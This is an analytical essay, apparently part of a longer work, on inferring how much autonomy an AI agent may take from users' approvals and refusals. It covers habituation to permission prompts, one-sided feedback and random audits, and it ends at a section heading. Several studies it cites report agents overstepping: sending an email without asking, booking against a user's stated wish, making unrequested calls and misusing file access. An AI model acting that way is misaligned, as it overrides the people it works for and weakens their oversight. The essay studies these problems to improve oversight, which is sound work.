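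Unlike a plain approval, those options distinguish consent to one action from permission to act without asking in future. Someone who answers "yes, but ask me next time" gives only the consent. On average, participants chose "always" 34% of the time and "never" 11% of the time, so in more than half of cases they wanted the assistant to ask again. A gateway that records only approvals and denials would count every "yes, but ask me next time" as a step towards not asking.

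The researchers then built a program to predict the answers. They gave a language model each participant's earlier decisions, age range, education, gender and attitudes to AI and privacy, along with recommendations based on people who had made similar choices. The program correctly predicted 85.1% of 7,563 decisions from 181 people. Its accuracy was 94.4% on the 25.9% of decisions where it was most confident.

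Those decisions included only "always" and "never" answers, so the test left out every case in which the person wanted to decide again next time. Because 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions were to share, always predicting "share" would have been right 69.3% of the time. Without any of a person's history, the program was slightly less accurate than that, at 66.9%. With one to four earlier requests, its accuracy rose to 77.7%, which suggests that a person's own answers are far more useful than their demographics.

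The program's errors matter more than its average performance. Even with full history, it predicted "share" for 15.2% of the decisions where the person had said "never", so it would have overridden about 350 refusals.

Borrowing from similar users raised accuracy slightly, from 84.4% to 85.1%, and cut the share of refusals wrongly predicted as sharing from 17.9% to 15.2%. But the program tended to follow the recommendations even when they were wrong. Its accuracy was only 49.0% for one participant, who was relaxed about smart-home, travel and health data but strict about social, financial and shopping data. Wu and colleagues suspect that it carried the participant's attitude toward each group of data over to the other. The statistician's two projects would cause the same kind of error.

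*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) also groups similar users. It describes PlowPilot, a browser agent that asks for input only when a model fitted to the user's group predicts that the user would probably step in. Participants rated PlowPilot 36.8% higher on average than an earlier agent. All of them rated the earlier agent first, so practice or novelty may explain part of the difference. The ratings also measure satisfaction, not whether PlowPilot asked at the right moments.

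All the privacy decisions were hypothetical, and the researchers had primed people to think about privacy. Real users in a hurry may answer differently, sometimes without reading the request.

### The same user, different tasks

People can want very different amounts of control, even within one session. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students do five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

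| Task | Trust | Wish to be asked first |
|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | 3.80 | 2.40 |

For four of the tasks, the trust rating was higher than the wish to be asked, but for the email it was lower. The wish to be asked was significantly stronger for the email than for any other task, and all 20 students commented that the agent had sent it without asking. One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have paused for a review.

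Pochampally and colleagues suggest that students reacted to the email because it was irreversible and reached someone else, rather than because of the stakes, since the assignment check had higher stakes and caused no such reaction. But in the assignment check, the agent only picked out a file and looked for missing materials, and the student could check the result before submitting anything. The email was the only task in which the agent acted on the outside world. Students also rated it the least successful (3.70, against at least 4.30 for the others), which could explain some of the lower trust. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate these causes. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, and an agent that showed a draft first might have produced a different result.

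The students' ratings of how much they wanted to be asked varied less for the email (standard deviation 0.81) than for the other tasks (1.27 to 1.47). They largely agreed that an agent should ask before it sends an email, so software could start with that rule for everyone. They disagreed much more about tasks such as planning a schedule, where software would have more to learn from each person's own answers.

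The autonomy a user accepts can also drop suddenly. Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, asked 30 people to read logs of an imaginary user's week with an agent and rate their trust at three points, on a five-point scale. In one log, the user had asked the agent to confirm before booking study sessions, and it then booked one correctly but without asking. Across the logs, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points when the agent went from respecting the user's wishes to overstepping them, and rose by 1.27 when it went back to respecting them.

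Average trust fell from 4.43 to 3.43 over the sequence where the agent behaved well, overstepped and then behaved well again. A kernel that only reduces the weight of old answers at a fixed rate doesn't build in this asymmetry between losing and regaining trust. If real users react the same way, one complaint about an unauthorized action should probably cancel more than one earlier approval.

### Predicted consent

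All of these estimators predict whether a user would consent, so at best they measure how much autonomy the user accepts. Their accuracy scores count a prediction as correct when it matches the person's answer, even if the answer was a mistake. In the study by Wu and colleagues, some requests included data that the tool didn't need. When participants believed the data was necessary, they agreed to share it 78.2% of the time. A program that predicted those answers perfectly would share the unnecessary data too.

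Asking people to state their preferences in advance doesn't remove the problem. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared approval of every action, automatic review by a model, and standing rules written by the users. The experiment distinguished a user's preferences from what the task required. For example, booking a ride to the airport is part of the task if the user requested it, but she may still want the agent to ask first. The users' own rules blocked less overreach than either of the other methods, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which summarizes the results for 113 participants.

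On the website, the statistician has approved 19 of 20 proposals to remove bookings. With a few hundred more answers, the software could estimate her approval rate almost exactly, but not how many of those bookings belonged to customers who planned to turn up. Estimating that would require booking records, tests of the software's own changes, or complaints.

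## Why an approval is weak evidence

The statistician approved 19 of the assistant's 20 proposals to remove bookings from the website. The log records each approval the same way, whatever she did before clicking yes. She may have looked up the bookings and checked that the customers had cancelled. Or she may have read the proposal without understanding it, hurried to finish before a meeting, or clicked yes out of habit after thirty harmless prompts in a row.

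If a user checked a proposed change before approving it, her approval is evidence that the change was safe and that she would accept others like it. If she didn't understand the proposal, her approval is almost no evidence of safety, though it may still show how much she is willing to allow. An approval given in a hurry or from habit mostly shows that she wanted to get past the prompt. That may be a reason to stop showing her that kind of prompt, but the action may still need a check.

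### What developers do with permission prompts

Developers describe all four kinds of approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports interviews with 18 software practitioners, held between June and August 2026, and a later survey in which 107 people answered questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another often approved requests without much thought because they were rushing to deliver something, and a third interviewee had approved an action but the agent did something they hadn't expected.

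Three interviewees looked less closely when the agent was working in a controlled environment, such as a sandbox that limits what it can damage. Their approvals may be sensible there, but it would be a mistake for software to use them to determine what the agent may do on a live system.

These are people's own accounts of their behaviour. The researchers suspect that more than a third have become less careful.

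Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about seven kinds of agent action, such as running destructive commands or reading files that contain secrets. Of these developers, 64% often approved at least one kind without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, the figure was 61%, only slightly lower than the 67% among the rest. So a designer can't assume that someone who works carefully also approves actions carefully. The statistician may check every regression in the notebook and still approve a command that installs a package without reading it closely.

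Developers who knew of the risks didn't review agents' actions more closely either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. A gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. But they don't treat these approvals as mistakes, because quickly approving a familiar or low-risk action can be reasonable.

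A user can read every word of an approval prompt and still not know what she is approving. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analyzed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, including lost data, leaked passwords and weaknesses that nobody had yet exploited. Shortcomings in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without prompting them, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. People filed these reports because something was wrong, so they can't show how common such prompts are.

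### Refusals in everyday use

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, reject only 3% of requests to take a single action. They reject 39% of the plans that the agent writes before starting a task.

A 97% approval rate isn't enough to show that many users are clicking through by reflex, though Anthropic argues that it suggests this. If 97% of the requests were harmless and useful, someone who read them all carefully would also approve 97%.

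The comparison with plans is suggestive, but it has another possible explanation. A plan contains more to disagree with than a single command, and a user may reject a safe plan because she would rather do the job another way. Still, the gap is a good reason to count the two kinds of approval separately. Software that added them together would give approval of a plan, where refusals are common, the same weight as approval of one more command.

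### A planted command

Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study to find out whether people notice a dangerous request. They worked in an environment built for the study. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

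Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped the command. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The company was arguing for its own product, an automated checker that blocked 89% of the same commands. In its article, the company announces that the checker will replace most of the prompts. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so a destructive command put nothing of theirs at risk. The statistician might look harder at a command that could delete her own survey data. Being evaluated may have made the testers more careful than usual, but they may have assumed the evaluation was about their code.

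The fall from 17% to 5% is also hard to interpret. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people at different points in a session rather than tracking the same person over time. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers were in each group or whether the timing of the command was randomized. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Habituation, the decline in attention to a prompt that someone has seen many times, is the most obvious explanation and matches what developers say in interviews, but the study doesn't rule out others.

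### What one approval is worth

A likelihood ratio needs two rates. The testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands, but the article doesn't give their approval rate for safe ones. Suppose it was 99%. Then

approval: 99% / 86.4% = 1.15 to 1 in favour of "safe"

denial: 13.6% / 1% = 13.6 to 1 in favour of "dangerous"

Suppose 50 of every 1,000 commands are dangerous. At these rates, users approve about 984 of the 1,000, including 43 of the dangerous ones. An approved command is dangerous 4.4% of the time, only slightly less than the 5% rate for all commands. Users deny about 16 commands, 7 of them dangerous, so a denied command is dangerous about 42% of the time.

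Likelihood ratios from separate observations multiply, so it takes about 19 approvals, each with a ratio of 1.15, to offset one denial with a ratio of 13.6. At the late-session catch rate of 5%, the ratios are only 1.04 for an approval and 5 for a denial, so it takes about 39 approvals to offset one denial.

The statistician has approved 19 proposals to remove bookings and denied one. If these rates applied to her, and such proposals were either all safe or all dangerous, her one denial would almost exactly cancel out her 19 approvals. Together, her answers would give the assistant almost no evidence about whether removing bookings is safe.

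The assumed 99% approval rate for safe commands affects the weight of a denial much more than that of an approval. In everyday use, people approve 97% of requests. If nearly all of those requests are safe, the approval rate for safe commands must also be close to 97%, and a denial would then favour "dangerous" by 4.5 to 1 and offset about 13 approvals. But even if users approved every safe command, an approval would favour "safe" by only 1.16 to 1, because users also approve so many dangerous commands.

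People also refuse safe actions for reasons unrelated to danger. If the statistician often rejects charts because she dislikes the colours, her denials in the notebook are mostly evidence of her taste. A designer would have to estimate the two rates separately for each kind of action.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about an agent's requests, half of which broke a restriction set by the user. In one scenario, the user has said that an auditor may receive only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so only someone who knows both the restriction and what the agent did earlier can see the problem.

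Participants who saw a conventional prompt with a short description of the next step approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Those who saw the user's restriction, the exact action, the relevant history, and a sentence explaining the steps' combined effect approved 24.2%.

The other experiment is *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, in which one group had to approve or deny every action. That group let through 40.3% of the actions that went beyond the assigned task. The table applies the same calculation to each study, with "bad" meaning dangerous, unsafe or beyond the task:

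| Study | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | An approval favours "good" by | A denial favours "bad" by | Approvals to offset one denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers, all sessions | 86.4% | 99% (assumed) | 1.15 | 13.6 | About 19 |
| Anthropic's testers, after 50 or more prompts | 95% | 99% (assumed) | 1.04 | 5 | About 39 |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.67 | 5.4 | About 3 |
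| Hossain and colleagues, fuller prompt | 24.2% | 85.8% | 3.55 | 5.4 | About 1 |
| Overreach experiment, approval of every action | 40.3% | 94.1% | 2.33 | 10.1 | About 3 |

Approvals were stronger evidence in the last two studies, but the conditions were easier. Participants only had to judge requests, whereas Anthropic's testers also had coding to do. Between a third and a half of the requests were bad, so participants had frequent reminders to pay attention. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when bad requests are rare, as they usually are in everyday work.

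Some approvals of "bad" requests may not have been mistakes. In the overreach experiment, 88% of the group approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had asked for the call, but some participants may have welcomed it. Only 21% approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling.

The fuller prompt roughly doubled the value of an approval as evidence, but it also roughly doubled the median time per decision, from 16 to 33 seconds, and participants refused slightly more of the harmless requests. Most of the improvement seems to have come simply from showing people the facts. Another group saw the same facts in a plain chronological log and approved 32.5% of the unsafe requests. With 20 people in each group, the difference between that and the fuller prompt's 24.2% could be due to chance.

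Software that learns from approvals should therefore record what each prompt showed. If the statistician agrees to "remove 14 bookings, 3 of which are for next week", her answer deserves more weight than if she agrees to "run cleanup script".

### Why a hundred approvals don't add up

Multiplying the likelihood ratios assumes that each approval is an independent judgement. At a ratio of 1.15 each, a hundred approvals would raise an assistant's confidence in "safe" from 50% to 99.9999%.

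But the same average rates could come from a mix of two kinds of user. Suppose 12.7% of users read every request and refuse all the dangerous ones, while the rest read none. Everyone also refuses 1% of requests for reasons unrelated to danger. Overall, users still approve 99% of safe commands and stop 13.6% of dangerous ones, so a single approval still multiplies the odds that a command is safe by 1.15.

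A hundred approvals are no stronger evidence that the requests are safe than one approval is, with a likelihood ratio of only 1.15 in both cases. A run of approvals of any length could come from any user if the requests are safe, but only from the 87.3% who don't read them if the requests are dangerous.

A long run of approvals can be weaker evidence than a short one. Suppose users who never read requests approve everything, and only readers refuse safe ones. To keep the averages the same, readers would have to make up 13.6% of users and refuse about 7% of safe requests. A reader would then almost certainly refuse something within a hundred requests. An unbroken run of that length therefore suggests that the user isn't reading, which makes her approvals almost no evidence at all.

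| Approvals in a row | Every approval is a fresh judgement | Some users never read, but everyone refuses a few requests | Some users never read, and only readers refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.15 to 1 | 1.15 to 1 | 1.15 to 1 |
| 10 | 3.9 to 1 | 1.15 to 1 | 1.07 to 1 |
| 100 | About 800,000 to 1 | 1.15 to 1 | 1.00 to 1 |

In *Too good to be true*, Gunn and colleagues (2016) describe the same effect in archaeology, legal evidence and the tests cryptographers use to find prime numbers. Once they allow for a small chance that the whole process has failed, more unanimous evidence can reduce confidence in a conclusion. They find that even low failure rates make high confidence very hard to reach. For approvals, the failure would be a user who has stopped reading, and the developers' surveys suggest that this isn't rare.

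Real users probably fall between the columns, since the same person may read closely in the morning and click through prompts in the afternoon. The study of Anthropic's testers can't show where, because that would take several planted commands per person to see whether the same people kept catching them. Without that information, a designer could cap how much a run of approvals adds to an estimate. The statistician's five objections about transactions called for a similar limit, because they were all based on one tip from a colleague.

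### Habit or justified confidence

Records from real projects show approval rising with experience, though the reason is harder to establish. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied how people review code written by agents on GitHub, a website where developers share and discuss code. An agent submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes, and a reviewer can approve it, request changes or just comment. The study covered 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025, by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such requests.

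Reviewers approved 30.1% of the requests in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second half. Of these reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest didn't change. When the researchers sorted the reviews into ten groups by the reviewer's experience, approval rose from 27.9% in the first group to 42.4% in the last. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review to 0.79.

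Yu and colleagues think habituation best explains the rise in approvals of agents' requests. Reviewers whose approval rates rose tended to write fewer comments, and the typical size of a request hardly changed, so later requests weren't obviously easier. People also became less willing to approve code written by humans in the same projects, so they weren't simply becoming more lenient about everything. In January, they approved 30.7% of agents' requests and 37.8% of humans'. By June, the approval rate for humans had fallen to 29.1%, about ten points below the rate for agents.

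Most of this evidence would look the same if the agents had improved. Better code deserves more approvals and gives reviewers less to comment on, so fewer comments don't necessarily mean less careful reading. Better agents would also pull ahead of human programmers. The study didn't measure code quality, and during 2025 developers updated all four of the agents that it analyzed individually.

The researchers tried to separate the reviewer's experience from the passage of time. If the agents had improved for everyone, approval should have risen with the date. In their analysis, it rose instead with the number of reviews a person had done, and hardly at all with the date. This is the best evidence that the reviewers themselves changed, but it isn't decisive, because each reviewer's count also rises over time, which makes the two effects hard to separate. A reviewer could also have good reasons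 to change, such as learning which kinds of request an agent handles well.

A long wait before an approval doesn't prove that the reviewer read carefully. The median time between an agent opening a request and someone reviewing it rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but Yu and colleagues think the requests were probably sitting in a queue. An assistant could similarly mistake a slow approval for a thoughtful one when the user was just away.

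In the study of Anthropic's testers, the commands were known to be dangerous, so better code can't explain why fewer people stopped them late in a session, but the work was artificial. The GitHub reviews came from real work, but nobody knows how many of the approvals were mistakes. Together, the two studies make it likely that habituation is part of the explanation, but they don't show how large a part. Researchers could find out by planting known faults in code that people are reviewing for their own projects, or by tracking how many approved changes later caused problems.

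The reason reviewers approve more changes over time helps determine whether they are wrong to do so, but it matters less for software that learns from their approvals. If a reviewer approves the fiftieth change because the first 49 worked well, her confidence may be justified, but she hasn't necessarily checked the fiftieth. Software that treats her approval as new evidence is counting the evidence from the first 49 changes twice.

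## When only some actions receive feedback

Suppose the statistician read every prompt closely and never gave a wrong answer. Her answers would be excellent evidence about the actions the assistant asked about, but the log would still contain no answers about the actions it took without asking. This problem is called *one-sided feedback*, and it differs from noise. A designer can reduce noise by collecting more answers or writing clearer prompts, but more answers about doubtful actions don't show what she thinks of the actions the assistant never doubted.

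### Selective labels

Judges create the same gap in court records. A court finds out whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases them on bail. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) describes such outcomes as selectively labelled, because a human decision determines which ones anyone sees, so the visible cases aren't a random sample. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) formalise this in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*. Let *Y* be the outcome, *X* what the records contain about a case, and *D* = 1 a decision that lets the outcome be seen. A designer wants P(*Y* | *X*), the chance of the outcome for any case with those recorded details, but a program trained on the records learns P(*Y* | *X*, *D* = 1), the chance among only those cases that a human had already judged safe enough to release.

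An assistant's log has two such gaps, because the user's answer and the action's effect go missing in different places:

| What the assistant did | What she thinks of the action | Whether it does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Asked, and she approved | Known | Known if somebody notices |
| Asked, and she denied | Known | Unknown, because it never ran |
| Acted alone | Unknown unless she objects | Known if somebody notices |

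A denied action is like a defendant in jail, since it never gets the chance to go wrong.

The gaps also make some changes to the assistant easier to evaluate than others. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) describes the author's consulting work for a small-loans company that wanted to compare a program with its loan officers. The company could look up whether a borrower repaid a loan that an officer had made and the program would have refused, but it had no repayment record for loans that an officer had refused and the program would have made. Likewise, a designer who wants to know whether the assistant could ask less can check how often the user denied the actions it would stop asking about, but there are no answers to check when the question is whether it should ask more. An ordinary log can therefore provide evidence for widening the assistant's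 autonomy more easily than for narrowing it.

If an assistant treats missing feedback as approval, the users who seldom complain will look the most satisfied. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, study the same mistake in medical data that records untested people as healthy. If doctors test one group less than another, a program trained on those records could learn to underestimate illness in that group.

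### Apple tasting

Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, modeled one-sided feedback as a mathematical game. A learner sees apples one at a time and must taste or discard each one. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner never finds out whether the apples it discards were good. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, give spam filters as a real example, because people often don't check the messages a filter has removed.

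For an assistant, asking the user before acting corresponds to tasting an apple. Asking about an action the user would have approved wastes a question, like tasting a rotten apple. If the assistant acts without asking and the user would have refused, that is like discarding a good apple, and the assistant doesn't find out that it made a mistake.

One of the examples that Raman and colleagues analyze is easy to adapt to assistants. Suppose a user objects to exactly one kind of action out of an unlimited number, and the assistant doesn't know which. If she complained every time, the assistant would need only one mistake to identify it. If she objects only when asked, the assistant could repeat the mistake indefinitely, and it can find out only by asking about actions that are almost certainly fine. If she instead accepts exactly one kind of action, the assistant can ask about everything until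 her first approval tells it which kind she accepts, and only that last question is wasted. The two problems are equally hard when the assistant gets feedback on every action, but getting feedback only when it asks makes only the first one harder.

There is also a formula for how much harder it can get. Take a learner that, with full feedback, would make at most *M*₊ wasted tastings and *M*₋ wrong discards. Helmbold and colleagues showed how to convert it into one that copes with one-sided feedback over *T* apples, with

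expected mistakes ≤ *M*₊ + 2√(*T* × *M*₋)

Suppose an assistant with full feedback would ask at most 10 unnecessary questions and miss at most 5 objections, for 15 mistakes however long it ran. With one-sided feedback, the limit is 151 mistakes over 1,000 actions and 457 over 10,000. The assistant still learns, since the limit falls from 15% of actions to less than 5%, but the limit on total mistakes keeps rising because some answers are missing. These are worst-case limits, and a real assistant might do much better. If the user consistently follows one of finitely many possible rules for what she objects to, the number of mistakes need not keep growing. But Raman and colleagues prove that for some problems, growth with the square root of *T* is unavoidable.

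The converted learner sometimes tastes apples at random. According to *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024), every earlier method also used randomness, except those for some degenerate problems. Chase and Mehalel found a method that doesn't, though its limit on mistakes is somewhat higher. With or without randomness, the learner has to taste some apples that it would otherwise discard.

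The game counts every mistake equally, although on the website a wrong action can do far more harm than a wasted question.

### Asking only when unsure

A system that asks the user only about doubtful actions gets no feedback on the actions it confidently predicts the user would reject. Ou's permission gateway works this way, asking only when its predicted chance of approval lies between two thresholds. This seems to use the user's time efficiently, since an answer about a doubtful action should be more informative than an answer about an obvious one.

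Ou tested that idea by comparing the rule of asking about doubtful actions with one that asked the same number of questions about randomly chosen actions. The gateway correctly judged which side of the user's boundary an action fell on 76.5% of the time with questions about doubtful actions, and 78.4% of the time with questions about random ones.

Ou's explanation is that once the gateway becomes confident about a group of actions, it stops asking about them, so nothing corrects the estimate if it was wrong or if the user has changed her mind. The gateway gives old answers less weight, but that alone doesn't make it ask new questions.

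A second experiment, with five runs per condition, suggests that the abrupt change in the simulated user partway through the first experiment was not to blame. Random questions did better by 3.3 percentage points when the user's tolerance had no abrupt change, and by only 0.4 points when it did. An early mistake can therefore persist even if the user never changes.

All these gaps are small. In the main comparison, accuracy varied between runs by about 2 points for the gateway's rule and 4 points for random questions, so the 1.9-point difference could easily be chance and doesn't show that random questions are better. Still, the result, which Ou reports as negative, removes the reason to expect that asking only about doubtful actions will also teach the gateway the most. A designer could keep the rule for deciding when to interrupt and add some random questions for learning.

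### Complaints that come late or never

When an assistant acts alone and something goes wrong, users still give feedback, but often not for weeks. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) followed 302,600 changes that five coding assistants made in 6,299 public software projects. In one change, GitHub Copilot replaced a number with a named constant but never defined the constant, which made the program fail. A maintainer fixed it more than three weeks later. In another project, an undefined variable remained for 42 days.

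The researchers ran automatic code checkers before and after each change, then looked at whether the problems it introduced were still in the project's latest version. Of 464,900 such problems, 22.7% remained. Most of the problems the checkers found were untidy code rather than bugs, and in a hand-checked sample about 14% weren't real problems. Maintainers may also have noticed some of the remaining problems and decided they weren't worth fixing.

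Problems that nobody fixes early may tend to stay, so waiting longer may not help much. Among problems less than three months old, 21.3% survived, compared with 22.8% of those more than nine months old. If maintainers had kept removing problems at a steady rate, far fewer of the old ones would have survived. The two groups came from different changes, so this is only weak evidence. Acceptance into a project is also a poor substitute for checking the results. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) reports that bug fixes written by agents weren't consistently better when projects accepted them faster or more often.

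Delayed or missing complaints can make an assistant look more reliable than it is. Suppose 40 of its 800 unsupervised actions were bad, only a quarter of those ever lead to a complaint, and 30% of the complaints arrive within a week. After a week the log contains three complaints, so the failure rate appears to be 0.4% when it is actually 5%. Software that counts every week without a complaint as a success will give its newest work the highest success estimates, because complaints about that work have had the least time to arrive.

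Many users never complain. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to classify 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT models. The model labeled 63% of them as containing some kind of failure. In 79% of the failures, the user gave no overt sign of a problem, and in only 12% was the failure clearly visible. In the most common pattern, which Potts and Sudhof call the walkaway, the conversation just stops.

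The 79% probably exaggerates how reluctant people are to complain. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message, before seeing any answer, so the log could not contain an objection. Among conversations with more than one user message, the figure was 50%. A user who leaves abruptly may also have got what she wanted. AI models did all the classification, and although two of them agreed on 94% of cases, they could share the same errors.

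This also helps explain why Liu, Zhang and Choi found feedback in most of the second messages they labelled by hand in the same collection. Most people don't write again, but those who do often say what was wrong.

The chats date from 2023 and 2024, so Potts and Sudhof had four newer models answer 2,000 single messages from them. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and the vast majority of the remaining failures were still invisible. The fall is good evidence of progress, but no user saw the new answers, so the test can't show whether people now complain more.

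Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can often see that something doesn't work. The statistician is therefore more likely to complain about the notebook than about the database. Asking users how things turned out can recover some of the missing evidence, though they can't report errors they haven't noticed. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), 45 of 194 conversations contained a failure, and most of the failures could be recognized only by reading the conversation alongside the user's note about the outcome.

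### What a random audit adds

An *audit* is a check of an action that the assistant was allowed to take alone, chosen at random and not because it looked doubtful. Suppose 1,000 actions come up in a month. The assistant runs 800 alone and asks about 200, and the user denies 20. For now, assume that she denies exactly the bad ones. How many of the 1,000 were bad depends on what the designer assumes about the 800:

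| Method | Bad actions among the 800 | Bad actions overall |
|---|---|---|
| Count silence as consent | 0 | 2% |
| Count only her answers | 80 | 10% |
| Assume nothing | 0 to 800 | 2% to 82% |
| Audit 40 at random and find 2 bad | About 40 | About 6% |
| The same audit, with its margin of error | About 5 to 135 | 2.5% to 15.5% |

Counting silence as consent gives the lowest rate that her answers allow. Counting only her answers assumes that the 800 unanswered actions were as risky as the 200 she answered, although the assistant asked about those 200 because it doubted them. Without either assumption, the possible rates span 80 percentage points, because 80% of the actions have no answer. D'Amour describes the same kind of range for loans, where the width depends on how many applicants the program would accept but the officers had refused.

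Two of the 40 audited actions, or 5%, were bad. If the rest of the 800 are similar, about 40 of the 800 were bad, and adding her 20 denials gives 60 in 1,000, or 6%. But a sample of 40 gives only a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the audited rate, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate at least 95% of the time, runs from 0.6% to 17%. The two bad actions rule out the 2% figure, which required all 800 to be fine, but the audit can't rule out 10%.

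Even if every audit is clean, the failure rate may be well above zero. If 1% of actions were bad, the chance of 300 clean audits in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, so it takes about 300 clean audits to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Dividing three by the number of clean audits gives the approximate highest plausible rate at that confidence level. After 40 clean audits, the failure rate could still be about 7.5%, and it takes about 3,000 to conclude that it is below 0.1%.

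Finding no errors in audits of chart changes doesn't show that booking removals are safe. Some actions are also too rare for audits ever to show that they are safe. The assistant has proposed only 20 booking removals on the website, so even if somebody checked all 20 and found nothing wrong, the failure rate for future removals could still be about 14%.

The calculation also depends on who checks the changes. If the statistician catches only half of the bad database changes and finds two among the 40 the assistant shows her, about four were probably bad. An audit that relies on her judgement has the same errors as her ordinary approvals, so a test or a database engineer should check the changes instead.

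### Weighting by the chance of being asked

The 6% estimate is a simple case of *inverse probability weighting*, in which each checked action counts for

weight = 1 / probability of being checked

Each of the 800 actions had a 1 in 20 chance of an audit, so each bad action found counts as 20. The assistant always asked about the other 200, so each denial counts as one. The two bad actions found by audits count as 40, and the 20 denials bring the estimate to 60 bad actions. Audit rates can also vary by type of action. A designer could audit one in five changes to customer records and one in 50 chart changes, then count each bad record change found as 5 and each bad chart change found as 50.

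Weighting works only if the software has these probabilities and if checked and unchecked actions with the same recorded features are otherwise alike. The second condition often fails in court, because a judge may react to something about the defendant that isn't in the record. An assistant's software, by contrast, controls when to ask, so it can choose audits at random and log the probability each time. It can't do this for complaints, because the user decides whether to complain and nobody knows how likely she was to.

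The method fails when an action has no chance of being checked. If the assistant never asks before it runs tests, the log has no checked test runs to weight, and the weight itself, one divided by zero, is undefined. A large sample of other actions doesn't help because, as De-Arteaga and colleagues point out, anything a program predicts about a group it never sees is extrapolation from other groups. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) has the same limit, since it gives exact estimates only under assumptions that include some chance of seeing the outcome for every kind of case. A tiny chance is little better in practice. At one audit per 1,000 actions, a single bad result counts as 1,000 bad actions, so one audit can change the estimate dramatically.

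De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using expert judgement where feedback is missing, by treating a decision as correct if experienced people almost always make it for that kind of case. They tried this on calls to a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports to investigate. In the real data, it made almost no difference to accuracy. In a partly artificial version of the data, where the calls that staff confidently screened out really were low-risk, a program trained only on investigated calls did badly on the others, and its results on the investigated calls didn't reveal the problem.

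An assistant could use this idea if several database engineers all agreed that running tests needs no approval. It couldn't use its own consistency in the same way, since it would then be treating an action as safe because it always takes that action without asking.

### The cost of checking

Audits interrupt people, and 40 of them add 20% to the 200 questions the user already answers. At the median speeds that Hossain and colleagues measured for their conventional and fuller prompts, 40 audits would take 11 to 22 minutes, and 300 would take 80 to 165 minutes. The extra prompts may also increase habituation, which would make each answer less reliable.

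Audits also prevent few bad actions. If the assistant asks before acting, the 40 audits stop two bad actions, while about 38 more go ahead among the other 760. Checking afterwards is more convenient because she can review a batch when she has time, but by then the audited actions have already happened. She can still fix a chart, but it may be too late to recall an email or restore a deleted booking.

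The riskiest experiment would be to run denied actions to see what they would have done. A lender can approve a few doubtful loans at random and absorb the losses, but an assistant that sometimes ran changes the statistician had refused would be ignoring her decision, on a database that holds other people's bookings. It could run them on a copy of the database instead, which would reveal many mistakes but not whether a customer still planned to come.

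## How growing autonomy becomes over-trust

An assistant can become over-trusted without getting any worse. Suppose the statistician approves nearly everything it proposes, so the software lets it ask for approval less often. She now reviews fewer of its actions and sees fewer of its errors. As the prompts become routine, she also misses more errors in the actions she does review. The software treats the drop in reported errors as a sign that the assistant has become more reliable, and lets it ask even less often.

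### Three months of the loop

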